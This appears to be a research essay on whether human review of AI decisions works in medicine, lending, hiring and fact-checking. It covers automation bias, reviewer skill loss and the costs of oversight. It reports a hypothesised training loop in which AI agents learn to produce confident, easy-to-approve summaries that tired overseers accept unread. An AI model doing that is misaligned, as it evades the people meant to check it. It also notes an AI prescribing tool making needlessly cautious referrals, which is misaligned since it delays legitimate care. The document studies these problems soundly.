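In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same interface for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Compared with using the AI alone, adding a person lowered accuracy by four percentage points in the first task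 and raised it by 17 in the second. A rule requiring human approval could therefore help when a hospital first installs a system but do harm once a better version replaces it.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination of person and AI. When the two are about equally good, chance determines which scores higher in a given experiment, so using the higher score as the baseline sets it slightly too high. This bias is unlikely to explain a loss as large as 0.54. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that a poor reviewer and a poor AI can do better together than either does alone and still be wrong most of the time. Good overall results can also hide poor results for one group of patients. Outperforming both the person and the AI alone is therefore useful evidence about an oversight arrangement, but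 it would be a bad legal standard by itself.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, so the rest could not show whether the human added anything. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in many other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made mistakes that nobody noticed.

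The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten had told participants in any condition whether their answers were right. Where the AI explained its answers and people received this feedback, the combination tended to beat both alone (0.30, though this could be chance). Where people saw explanations without feedback, it did clearly worse (−0.31). No study had assigned feedback at random, so something else about those experiments may explain the difference. If feedback is the cause, oversight is more likely to work in diagnosis than in lending, where reviewers rarely learn whether a refusal was right.

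*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) found that a statistical combination of independent diagnoses from doctors and language models was more accurate than diagnoses from either group alone. The doctors evidently contributed useful information that the models lacked. Much of the gain in accuracy seems to disappear when one person sees the AI's answer and has to decide what to do with it.

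### Radiologists and wrong readings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

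| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists left more than half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. If the averages apply to the 40 test images, inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time and very experienced ones about 71%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have been right 70% of the time.

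The radiologists never read these mammograms without AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many they would have misjudged anyway. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also notes that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the answers. The result is strong evidence that radiologists can follow bad advice, but a poor estimate of how often they do so at work.

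*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), a small study of brain scans, found that experience protected readers from AI errors better than it had in mammography. The AI wrongly marked harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both times. Each group produced only 30 readings with the AI and 30 without, so the contrast with the mammography results may be partly due to chance.

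An error is harder to catch when the AI overlooks something than when it raises a false alarm, which at least shows the doctor where to look. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases. Without AI, they detected a median of 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39% with its prompts. With the prompts, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers could see these cancers, but the missing prompts seem to have led them to look elsewhere.

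Reviewers can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision about the patient. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports on trainee radiologists who received wrong risk estimates for breast images. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right category, they still followed the wrong estimate and changed their recommendation for the patient. An audit that compared only the categories would have missed these changes.

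### Unfair recommendations in hiring and lending

The EU AI Act also expects overseers to protect fundamental rights. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested whether professionals correct unfair recommendations. Their experiment, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, involved 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Human resources staff earned more if an applicant they had hired was good at arithmetic, and bankers earned more if a borrower they had chosen had repaid more of a loan.

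About a third of the participants had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a model that used applicants' gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The rest saw recommendations from a model that ignored both. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to treat applicants unfairly.

Participants followed the fair and biased models equally often. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the biased one they favoured men. The biased model also led to unfair treatment of Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. Overseers who knew about the bias, and had full power to reject the recommendations, still let it affect their choices.

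They did this while ignoring much of the advice. Even when the AI rated one applicant much more highly, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by consistently following either model, yet people with AI earned no more than people without it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm, where many would have expected automation bias. The overrides did not remove the unfairness, though an auditor might see their frequency as a sign of vigorous oversight.

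Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair model to suit their own preferences. Their data only partly support this. People's stated preferences influenced their choices, but to the same degree with either model as with no model. The AI did not make prejudiced people's choices more prejudiced, as the researchers had feared it might.

In follow-up interviews, professionals said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that individual oversight is not enough and that organisations need to monitor the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions, which is close to Green's argument for institutional oversight. Monitoring would have revealed the bias against women, which nobody could have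 recognised from a single pair of applicants.

### Doctors with language models

Doctors working with language models often make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct answers. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written cases of kidney disease to 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists. One group worked without AI. The other diagnosed each case, then saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5 and could revise their answers. An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the doctor's top three.

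In two earlier related trials, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians difficult cases with or without access to GPT-4, and Everett and colleagues (2026) tested two ways for doctors and AI to work through cases together.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues, accuracy | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
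| Bentegeac and colleagues, right diagnosis in top three | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In all three studies, doctors with AI did worse than the AI alone. In the kidney trial, this was mainly because doctors relied on the AI too little. They gave a wrong first answer 178 times when GPT-5's suggestion was right, and corrected only 85 of those answers. Of the 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The doctors had recorded their own diagnosis first, which may explain both results. Penda Health's clinicians in Nairobi also formed their own view first and relied on the AI too little.

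These trials do not justify leaving diagnosis to the AI. They used written cases, which contain the relevant facts and have one right diagnosis, while a doctor in a clinic has to find out which facts matter. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat human comparators in only a third of direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Still, if an AI is right 77% of the time and only 58% of the final diagnoses are right after human review, the reviewers are introducing more errors than they correct.

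Other trials tested what happens when the AI is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that between June and August 2025, researchers in Pakistan gave six cases to 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. All the physicians could consult GPT-4o, but for half of them the researchers had inserted serious errors into its advice on three cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants used the AI, and those with the flawed advice reasoned significantly less well. Training did not make the physicians immune to the errors, but because all of them had received it, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse.

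In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured over-reliance in 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. An AI produced suggestions in every consultation but displayed them only in some. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three 74.6% of the time when they could see the suggestions and 62.3% when they could not. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. Doctors who could not see it did so in 38.8%, because the cases were misleading. Only the 17-point difference could be over-reliance, and it was not statistically significant. This comparison gives a better measure of over-reliance, because studies without it attribute to the AI mistakes that people would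 have made on their own. At least one of the researchers was affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the tool.

Fewer trials have tested AI in legal work. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave law students realistic legal tasks. Students who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model, produced deeper analysis, but some of the model's fabrications remained in their finished work. Students who used a tool that retrieved real legal sources submitted work with about as many fabrications as students without AI. The trial suggests that students do not reliably remove a model's false statements, even though citations are among the easiest things to check.

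### Why reviewers miss errors

People find it hard to keep looking for something that rarely appears. If an AI is wrong in one file out of 100, a loan officer who reviews 50 files a day will see an error about once every two days, and on most days her review will change nothing. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find objects in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. An experiment in which the AI is wrong in 12 cases out of 40 may therefore overstate how many errors reach patients but understate the share of errors that reviewers miss.

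Time pressure tempts reviewers to accept an AI's answer, because accepting it takes a second and checking it may take ten minutes. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. This makes human review less reliable in difficult cases, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

Reviewers who see an answer first also anchor on it, meaning they start from that answer and usually adjust too little. This happens with human advice too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Telling reviewers to distrust machines may therefore leave much of the problem unsolved. The doctors in the kidney trial may instead have anchored on their own first diagnosis.

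Fear of blame can discourage a doctor from overriding the AI, because if the AI turns out to be right, a record will show that she rejected its advice. In a 2025 experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues found that mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if an AI had detected it. But Sánchez notes that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may also be liable. Fear of blame could lead her to accept the AI's advice or to order unnecessary tests to protect herself. There is little direct evidence of how this fear affects real decisions, and less than there is for the effects of rare errors or anchoring.

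### What happens to skill

A reviewer's skill may also decline if she does the task less often or leaves part of it to the AI. The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, some in the three months before its introduction and the others in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures (226 of 795) and 22.4% of the later ones (145 of 648), a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

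The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Detection may have fallen for other reasons, such as the season, a change in local practice or a change in which patients had colonoscopies without AI. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for several differences, but they could not adjust for those they had not measured. Three months is also too short to show whether the decline would continue, stop or reverse.

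Even if the AI caused the decline, the doctors may have kept their skill but become used to waiting for a prompt, and so searched less actively without one. A reminder might restore their attention, but if they had lost the ability to recognise flat or unusual growths, they would need practice to recover it. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, test everyone without it, and test them again after a period without AI.

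Sánchez found no other direct evidence of skill loss among doctors who use AI. Clinicians can also gain skill from an AI tool, as Penda's seem to have done.

There is stronger experimental evidence that AI can prevent people from learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with a code library they had not used before. Those with an AI assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which anyone overseeing an AI programmer has to do. People who asked the assistant to explain concepts tended to learn more than people who had it write the code. The quiz came straight after one short session, so it is unclear whether the gap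 would last or would close with more practice.

A larger experiment supports the idea that design matters. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did better during practice but 17% worse than other students on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. In hospitals, the danger may be greatest for trainees, who could qualify without ever learning to read scans without AI. Tests of experienced staff would not reveal this problem until those trainees had replaced them.

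### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make the problem worse and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, yet they have to take over when it cannot handle a problem.

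The user of an AI agent has to approve actions, follow a long plan and judge whether each step is safe while trying to do her own work. The agent produces plans, messages and code faster than she can read them. After enough harmless requests for permission, she approves the next one without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was right if it passed automatic tests.

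They also describe how training could make this worse. A developer might treat each approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve confident summaries and simple plans because they are easy to read, training would make the agent produce more of them. Later users would then see fewer signs of trouble and approve even more. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and have not measured it.

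The evidence for the broader claim varies in quality. Research on automation has long supported the idea that operators lose track of a system they only watch. Much of the evidence about agents is programmers' accounts of their own work. Mitchell and colleagues also cite reduced connectivity between parts of the brain when people write essays with a language model. That could mean only that the task took less effort, and it does not show that people were less able to write afterwards. It is therefore fairly safe to say that watching an agent makes people inattentive, but much less certain that it does lasting damage to their judgement.

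Mitchell and colleagues want developers and deployers to share responsibility for the remedies. They say developers should have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, ask users what assumption their approval depends on, and require explicit confirmation before an action with serious consequences. To save users' attention for decisions that need it, developers should let them set limits within which the agent can act freely, group related actions into one review, and leave mechanical checks to software.

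Deployers should schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should not let anyone who benefits from an approval give it, and should drop productivity targets that punish careful review. They can plant known errors in the agent's output, and give overseers who start to miss them a break or more training.

Planted errors are the most promising of these remedies because they measure whether oversight works. At an error rate of one in 100, an employer would have to check about 5,000 reviewed files, and know the right answer in each, to find 50 natural errors. With planted errors, the employer already knows the answers. Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, if Wolfe and colleagues' results carry over. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may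 learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. For instance, a reviewer could learn to recognise the planted errors by their style. Mitchell and colleagues do not report a trial of the whole package.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their reply is convincing for people who supervise agents directly, but an organisation can also adapt by requiring fewer approvals and limiting what the agent can do.

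### When a lost skill matters

A more fundamental reply is that people lose nothing of value when they lose a skill they no longer need. Few accountants can add long columns of figures as fast as their predecessors, and their clients are no worse off. The colonoscopy figures give this some support. In two randomised trials that Sánchez cites, AI raised the share of procedures in which doctors found an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If AI adds that much when it is on, and having used it lowers detection by six points when it is off, patients as a whole gain if it is on in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. Patients at a clinic where it is always on would have little reason to care how well their doctor does without it, unless it broke down.

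The reply is right where a system works safely without anybody checking it. A nurse who photographs a patient's eye for an autonomous screening system does not need to be able to diagnose eye disease. But the reply fails where the law allows a system into use because a skilled person will be there to correct it. Both the US exemption for some clinical software and the oversight duties in the EU AI Act depend on such a person. Her skill is still needed because the regulator chose it as a substitute for other protections. If using the AI erodes that skill, the software stays on the market without the safeguard that justified allowing it.

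Regulators could accept the loss of skill and require the AI to be safe without a reviewer, with the testing and liability that this implies. Or they could keep relying on reviewers and make deployers show that those reviewers can still do the job. Regulators would be inconsistent if they said that doctors no longer need to read scans unaided, yet treated the system as safe because doctors can.

Ordinary work records will rarely be enough to show that an individual doctor has kept her skill. The Polish endoscopists performed an average of 76 colonoscopies each without AI over the six months. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% in one doctor with reasonable confidence would take about 800 procedures before the hospital introduced AI and another 800 after. A hospital could instead test doctors without AI on recorded examinations with known answers, once before it installs the system and regularly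 afterwards. The test would have to include the kinds of growth that the AI tends to miss, because patients depend on the doctor to find those.

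## What oversight costs and when it is worth the cost

A hospital has to pay for the time its doctors spend checking the AI's answers and being tested without AI. Reviewers also do harm when they overturn correct answers. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many errors reviewers catch and how serious its errors are.

### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches, and *L* the loss from each error that gets through. A review costs *c*, mostly in the reviewer's time. The reviewer also wrongly overturns a share *f* of the right answers, and each of these mistakes costs *L* as well. On average, a review pays when

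*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *L*.

Human review is worthwhile when the loss it prevents is greater than the cost of the review plus the loss from the reviewer's own mistakes.

Suppose an error costs $10,000 and a review costs $50. The reviewer catches 40% of errors, slightly fewer than the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, and overturns 1% of right answers. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a review prevents $200 of losses on average and costs $145, including $95 from new mistakes, so it is worth doing. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, a review by the same reviewer prevents $40 of losses and costs $149, because she has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to overturn. With these figures, review breaks even when the AI is wrong about 3.7% of the time.

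Higher stakes do not justify review in the second case, because raising *L* also raises the loss from the reviewer's own mistakes. In 1,000 cases with ten AI errors, she removes four and adds about ten, so review increases losses whether an error costs a hundred dollars or a million. Even if her time were free, review would be worthwhile only when the AI was wrong more than 2.4% of the time.

The stakes matter more when missing an AI's error and wrongly overriding the AI have different costs. A doctor who wrongly rejects an AI's all-clear may only order an unnecessary scan. If the scan costs $1,000, reviewing an AI that is wrong 1% of the time is worthwhile once a missed error costs more than about $15,000. A law that requires review of every case simply because the stakes are high therefore assumes that wrong overrides are rare or cheap.

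### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Suppose the AI with the 1% error rate also gives a confidence score, and the 10% of cases with the lowest scores contain 60% of the errors. If the reviewer checks only those cases, they see 100 out of 1,000, and the AI is wrong in six of them. At that 6% error rate, each review prevents $240 of losses and costs $144, so selective review is worth the cost. In the other 900 cases, each review would prevent about $18 of losses and cost $150.

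The table shows the results for 1,000 cases if the errors are equally concentrated at both error rates. The mistakes include correct answers that the reviewer overturned, and the total cost includes her time.

| Cases reviewed | Mistakes left, AI wrong 5% of the time | Total cost | Mistakes left, AI wrong 1% of the time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $500,000 | 10 | $100,000 |
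| All | 39.5 | $445,000 | 15.9 | $209,000 |
| Least certain 10% | 38.7 | $392,000 | 8.5 | $90,400 |

Selective review wins even at the 5% error rate, where reviewing everything already pays, because reviews of the more certain cases lose money.

All of this depends on good uncertainty estimates. If the scores contained no information, the flagged cases would have the same 1% error rate as the rest, and each review would lose money. In this example, reviewing the flagged tenth pays only if it contains at least 37% of the errors, which calibration alone cannot guarantee. Moderately good scores can meet this threshold, since putting 60% of the errors in the lowest tenth corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75, which is within the range that researchers report for language models on factual questions.

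Selective review may also make reviewers more alert, because errors are six times as common in the selected cases. Its main weakness is that nobody reviews the four errors the AI made with high confidence.

Cases that are hard for an AI may be hard for people too. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) considers ways of combining predictions from calibrated people and AI systems. Its main result is that it is difficult to guarantee that the combined prediction will be even as accurate as the least accurate person or system.

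For example, suppose an AI is confident about half of a hospital's scans and gets 90% of those right, but only 60% of the rest. A doctor gets 95% of the first group right and 55% of the second, so both are right 75% of the time overall. The doctor can't tell which scans are hard, so she reports 75% confidence on every one, which is calibrated because it matches her overall accuracy. On the doubtful scans, her 75% looks better than the AI's 60%, so the hospital sends those to her and leaves the rest to the AI. Overall accuracy falls to 72.5%, below what either would have achieved alone. The hospital needed to know her accuracy on the doubtful scans, not just her overall accuracy.

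### Dividing fact-checking between people and AI

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) measured when human judgement improves on an AI's in fact-checking. In 2024 they had 1,501 US adults judge whether statements written from Wikipedia pages were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw a calibrated estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following the AI. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and leave the rest to people.

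A second experiment compared five arrangements, with each participant judging 40 statements. The table also shows the AI's accuracy on its own. Times are averages over all statements, with those the AI decided counted as zero.

| Who decides | What people see from the AI | Accuracy | People's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | No estimate for the statement | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People | Its exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
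| People | One of three levels of probability | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI | – | 73.3% | None |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | Its exact estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No estimate for the statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

When people had to decide every statement, they were slightly less accurate than the AI alone, even with its help. Dividing the statements between people and the AI produced more accurate results than either approach. Almost all of the gain came from the division itself, because showing people the AI's estimate on the doubtful statements made no significant difference. The estimate did help when people decided every statement, and showing it as one of three levels worked as well as showing an exact percentage. A regulator could therefore accept a simple traffic-light display if it divided the cases in the right places.

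People's main problem was overconfidence in what they had found out themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weight the AI's estimate properly would have raised it by only 0.1 points. Professional radiologists had shown the opposite pattern in earlier research, so a remedy that works for amateurs may not work for experts.

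In these results, the best arrangement for human review avoided 1.6 more errors per 100 statements than the AI alone and took about 33 minutes of people's time, or roughly 21 minutes per error avoided. That is little time to spend preventing a false claim about a vaccine, but a lot to spend preventing a mistake about a footballer's birthplace.

The best division of work between people and AI changes as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues used their data on people's accuracy to predict results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, which classified 86.4% of statements correctly when it could search the web. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its advantage over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.4. Requiring people to decide every statement would lower accuracy to 83%. The prediction assumes that people respond to the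 new model's estimates as they did to the old one's. Even the remaining 0.4 points may overstate the benefit, because when the researchers examined 20 of the new model's apparent errors, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

### How much time checking takes back

Keeping people involved in fact-checking reduced the time that AI could save. Without any help, people spent 48 seconds on a statement, all of which they would have saved by leaving the decision to the AI. When they decided every statement with the AI's estimate in view, they still spent 45 seconds, which used up 92% of the potential saving. Dividing the statements between people and the AI used up about 41%. These participants were free to research each statement from the beginning, so a professional who only had to check a citation might lose much less of the saving.

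Reports from the professions tend to give the time AI saves on a task but not the time people spend checking its work. Becker's Hospital Review's *Denver Health's AI pilot cuts clinician workload* describes an eight-week trial of Nabla, an AI tool that drafts notes on patient visits. Fifty clinicians used it in more than 6,000 visits. According to a press release, they typed 40% less and did 13% less work after hours. Neither figure measures the time they spent reading and correcting the drafts.

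If an AI-drafted note saves a clinician four minutes of typing but takes two minutes to check, the clinician saves two minutes overall, or four by signing it unread. Reported time savings can therefore be highest where clinicians check the least, so a buyer should ask how many errors clinicians corrected in the notes.

Ferrario and colleagues object that researchers test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone, but ignore the size of the improvement and the effort it took. They want researchers to aim for "efficient complementarity", meaning gains that do not depend on constant monitoring, long deliberation or extensive retraining. By that standard, doubling everyone's working hours to avoid one more error in 1,000 cases is a failure in most settings.

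### Fewer second readings of mammograms

The best evidence that selective review can work in medicine comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The AI also marked suspicious areas. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and screening detected 29% more cancers. If the 44% refers to the number of readings, about one mammogram in eight still had a second reader.

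Detecting more cancers may not always help patients, because screening can find growths that would never have harmed them. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with or without AI.

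| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.41), although the university announced fewer missed cancers in its headline. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did so, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant. The AI group also had fewer invasive (75 compared with 89) and large (38 compared with 48) interval cancers, though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only descriptively.

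The sensitivity figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been diagnosed more than two years later, and others might never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up is too short to tell these cancers apart.

For hospitals short of radiologists, cutting reading by 44% while keeping results at least about as good is already a large gain. A second reading of a low-risk mammogram seldom finds anything, much like a review of the 900 confident cases in the earlier example. But a radiologist still read every mammogram in the trial, so the trial supports sending fewer cases to a second reader and does not test what would happen if nobody read the low-risk ones. It also cannot show how much of the improvement came from the AI's choice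 of cases and how much from its marks on the images.

### What the calculation leaves out

The formula counts only errors and money. It leaves out any legal right to a human decision, such as the one in the GDPR, and the dignity of being heard by a person.

The formula also treats each error as a separate event. If a software update makes an AI misread every scan from one type of machine, a reviewer who notices the fault can protect hundreds of later patients, so catching that first error is worth far more than *L*. Review is worth less than the formula implies when the same feature of a scan misleads both the reviewer and the AI, because she may catch 40% of errors on average but almost none of this kind.

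People behave differently when they expect someone to check. If a lender never reviews the applications its AI approves confidently, dishonest applicants can learn what to write to get a confident approval. A few random reviews would discourage this without adding much work. Selective review may also affect the reviewer's skill, because she sees fewer cases and nearly all of them are hard. She could get better at hard cases but lose her sense of what a normal one looks like, or she could tire faster.

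Another omission is that the organisation paying for the review may not suffer the loss. With the AI that is wrong 5% of the time, a review is worth $55 more than it costs. But if the hospital bears only a tenth of the loss from any mistake and patients bear the rest, the hospital's benefit is $20 and its cost is $59.50, so it will not pay for the review. A law can correct this by requiring the review or by making the hospital pay for more of the harm. The second approach lets the hospital find a cheaper way to prevent errors, but it works only if patients can discover and prove what went wrong.

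### Utah's acne prescriptions

The most practical objection to the formula is that nobody knows the values to put into it when a rule is written. The provider's test results may not hold for real patients, reviewers vary in ability, and there is no agreed measure of the harm from a wrong diagnosis. The usual reply is to start with full review and reduce it as evidence builds up.

Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. The state can suspend a rule for one company while it studies a new use of AI. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began offering Utah patients acne prescriptions that an AI writes after analysing a face scan and a medical history (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how review changes at each stage, and HealthDay gives the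 numbers of patients.

| Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors independently approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy |
| Next 400 | A doctor reviews prescriptions weekly, after the AI has sent them |
| Later patients | A doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions each month, and all cases with a reported harm or disagreement |

The state says that oversight in its pilots loosens "on evidence, not on schedule". A company can move past the first stage only if doctors agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the software never misses a "hard stop", a fixed rule that makes it block a case or pass it to a person. Hard stops in this pilot include pregnancy, severe acne and being under 18. After a severe adverse event, doctors must go back to reviewing everything.

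Reviewing every acne prescription would probably not pay for itself by catching errors. The pilot covers only eight creams and gels, and Nolla's chief executive says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Suppose a wrong prescription does $200 of harm on average and a review costs $20. Even if the AI were wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer like the one in the earlier example would prevent $8 of harm per prescription at a cost of about $22. The early reviews are worthwhile mainly because they show how often the AI is wrong. Utah limits the harm from errors mostly by restricting what the AI may prescribe and to whom.

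However, agreement is an imperfect measure of accuracy. If the AI were wrong 10% of the time, a single reviewer who caught 40% of its errors and overturned 1% of its right answers would still agree with it in 95.1% of cases, enough for it to pass the test. Two such reviewers, working independently, would both agree with it in about 92% of cases, and the AI would fail. Requiring a second doctor, as Utah does, therefore makes the test much stricter, unless seeing the AI's choice first leads both doctors to miss the same errors. The test would be better if the doctors chose a treatment before seeing the AI's.

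A hundred patients is also a small number. An AI that makes a serious mistake in 1 in 100 prescriptions has a 37% chance of making none in the first 100.

### What an earlier pilot found

More evidence comes from Utah, where Doctronic's software renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors reviewed every case. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or 97% counting those that a second doctor found appropriate after the first had asked for more information. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious, so about one request in 11 was referred unnecessarily.

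Utah considers overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Slides in State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. The comparison is useful because 91% agreement with the AI would be a poor result if doctors almost always agreed among themselves. But the sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, so the independent review the state has started should carry more weight.

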